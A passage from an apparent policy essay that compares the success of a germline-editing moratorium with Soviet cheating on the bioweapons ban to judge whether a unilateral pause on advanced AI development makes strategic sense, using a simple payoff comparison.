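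The difference between the effort that succeeded and the one that failed seems to be what a cheat could gain. An edited baby gave no country power over another, whereas Soviet leaders thought a secret arsenal might help them in a war. Verification doesn't explain the difference, since a fertility clinic is easier to hide than an anthrax factory. Advanced AI is closer to the weapons in what a cheat could gain, although its chips and data centers are easier to find.

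The Soviet case does offer some reassurance to a country that stops alone. The United States gave up its program and its rival cheated for years, but it suffered no obvious harm because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. If so, losing the race would be less disastrous than the first table assumes. If the loser kept even a quarter of the value of winning, a country whose rival paused would do slightly better by pausing too (0.63, against 0.62 for racing), but a country whose rival raced would still do better by racing.
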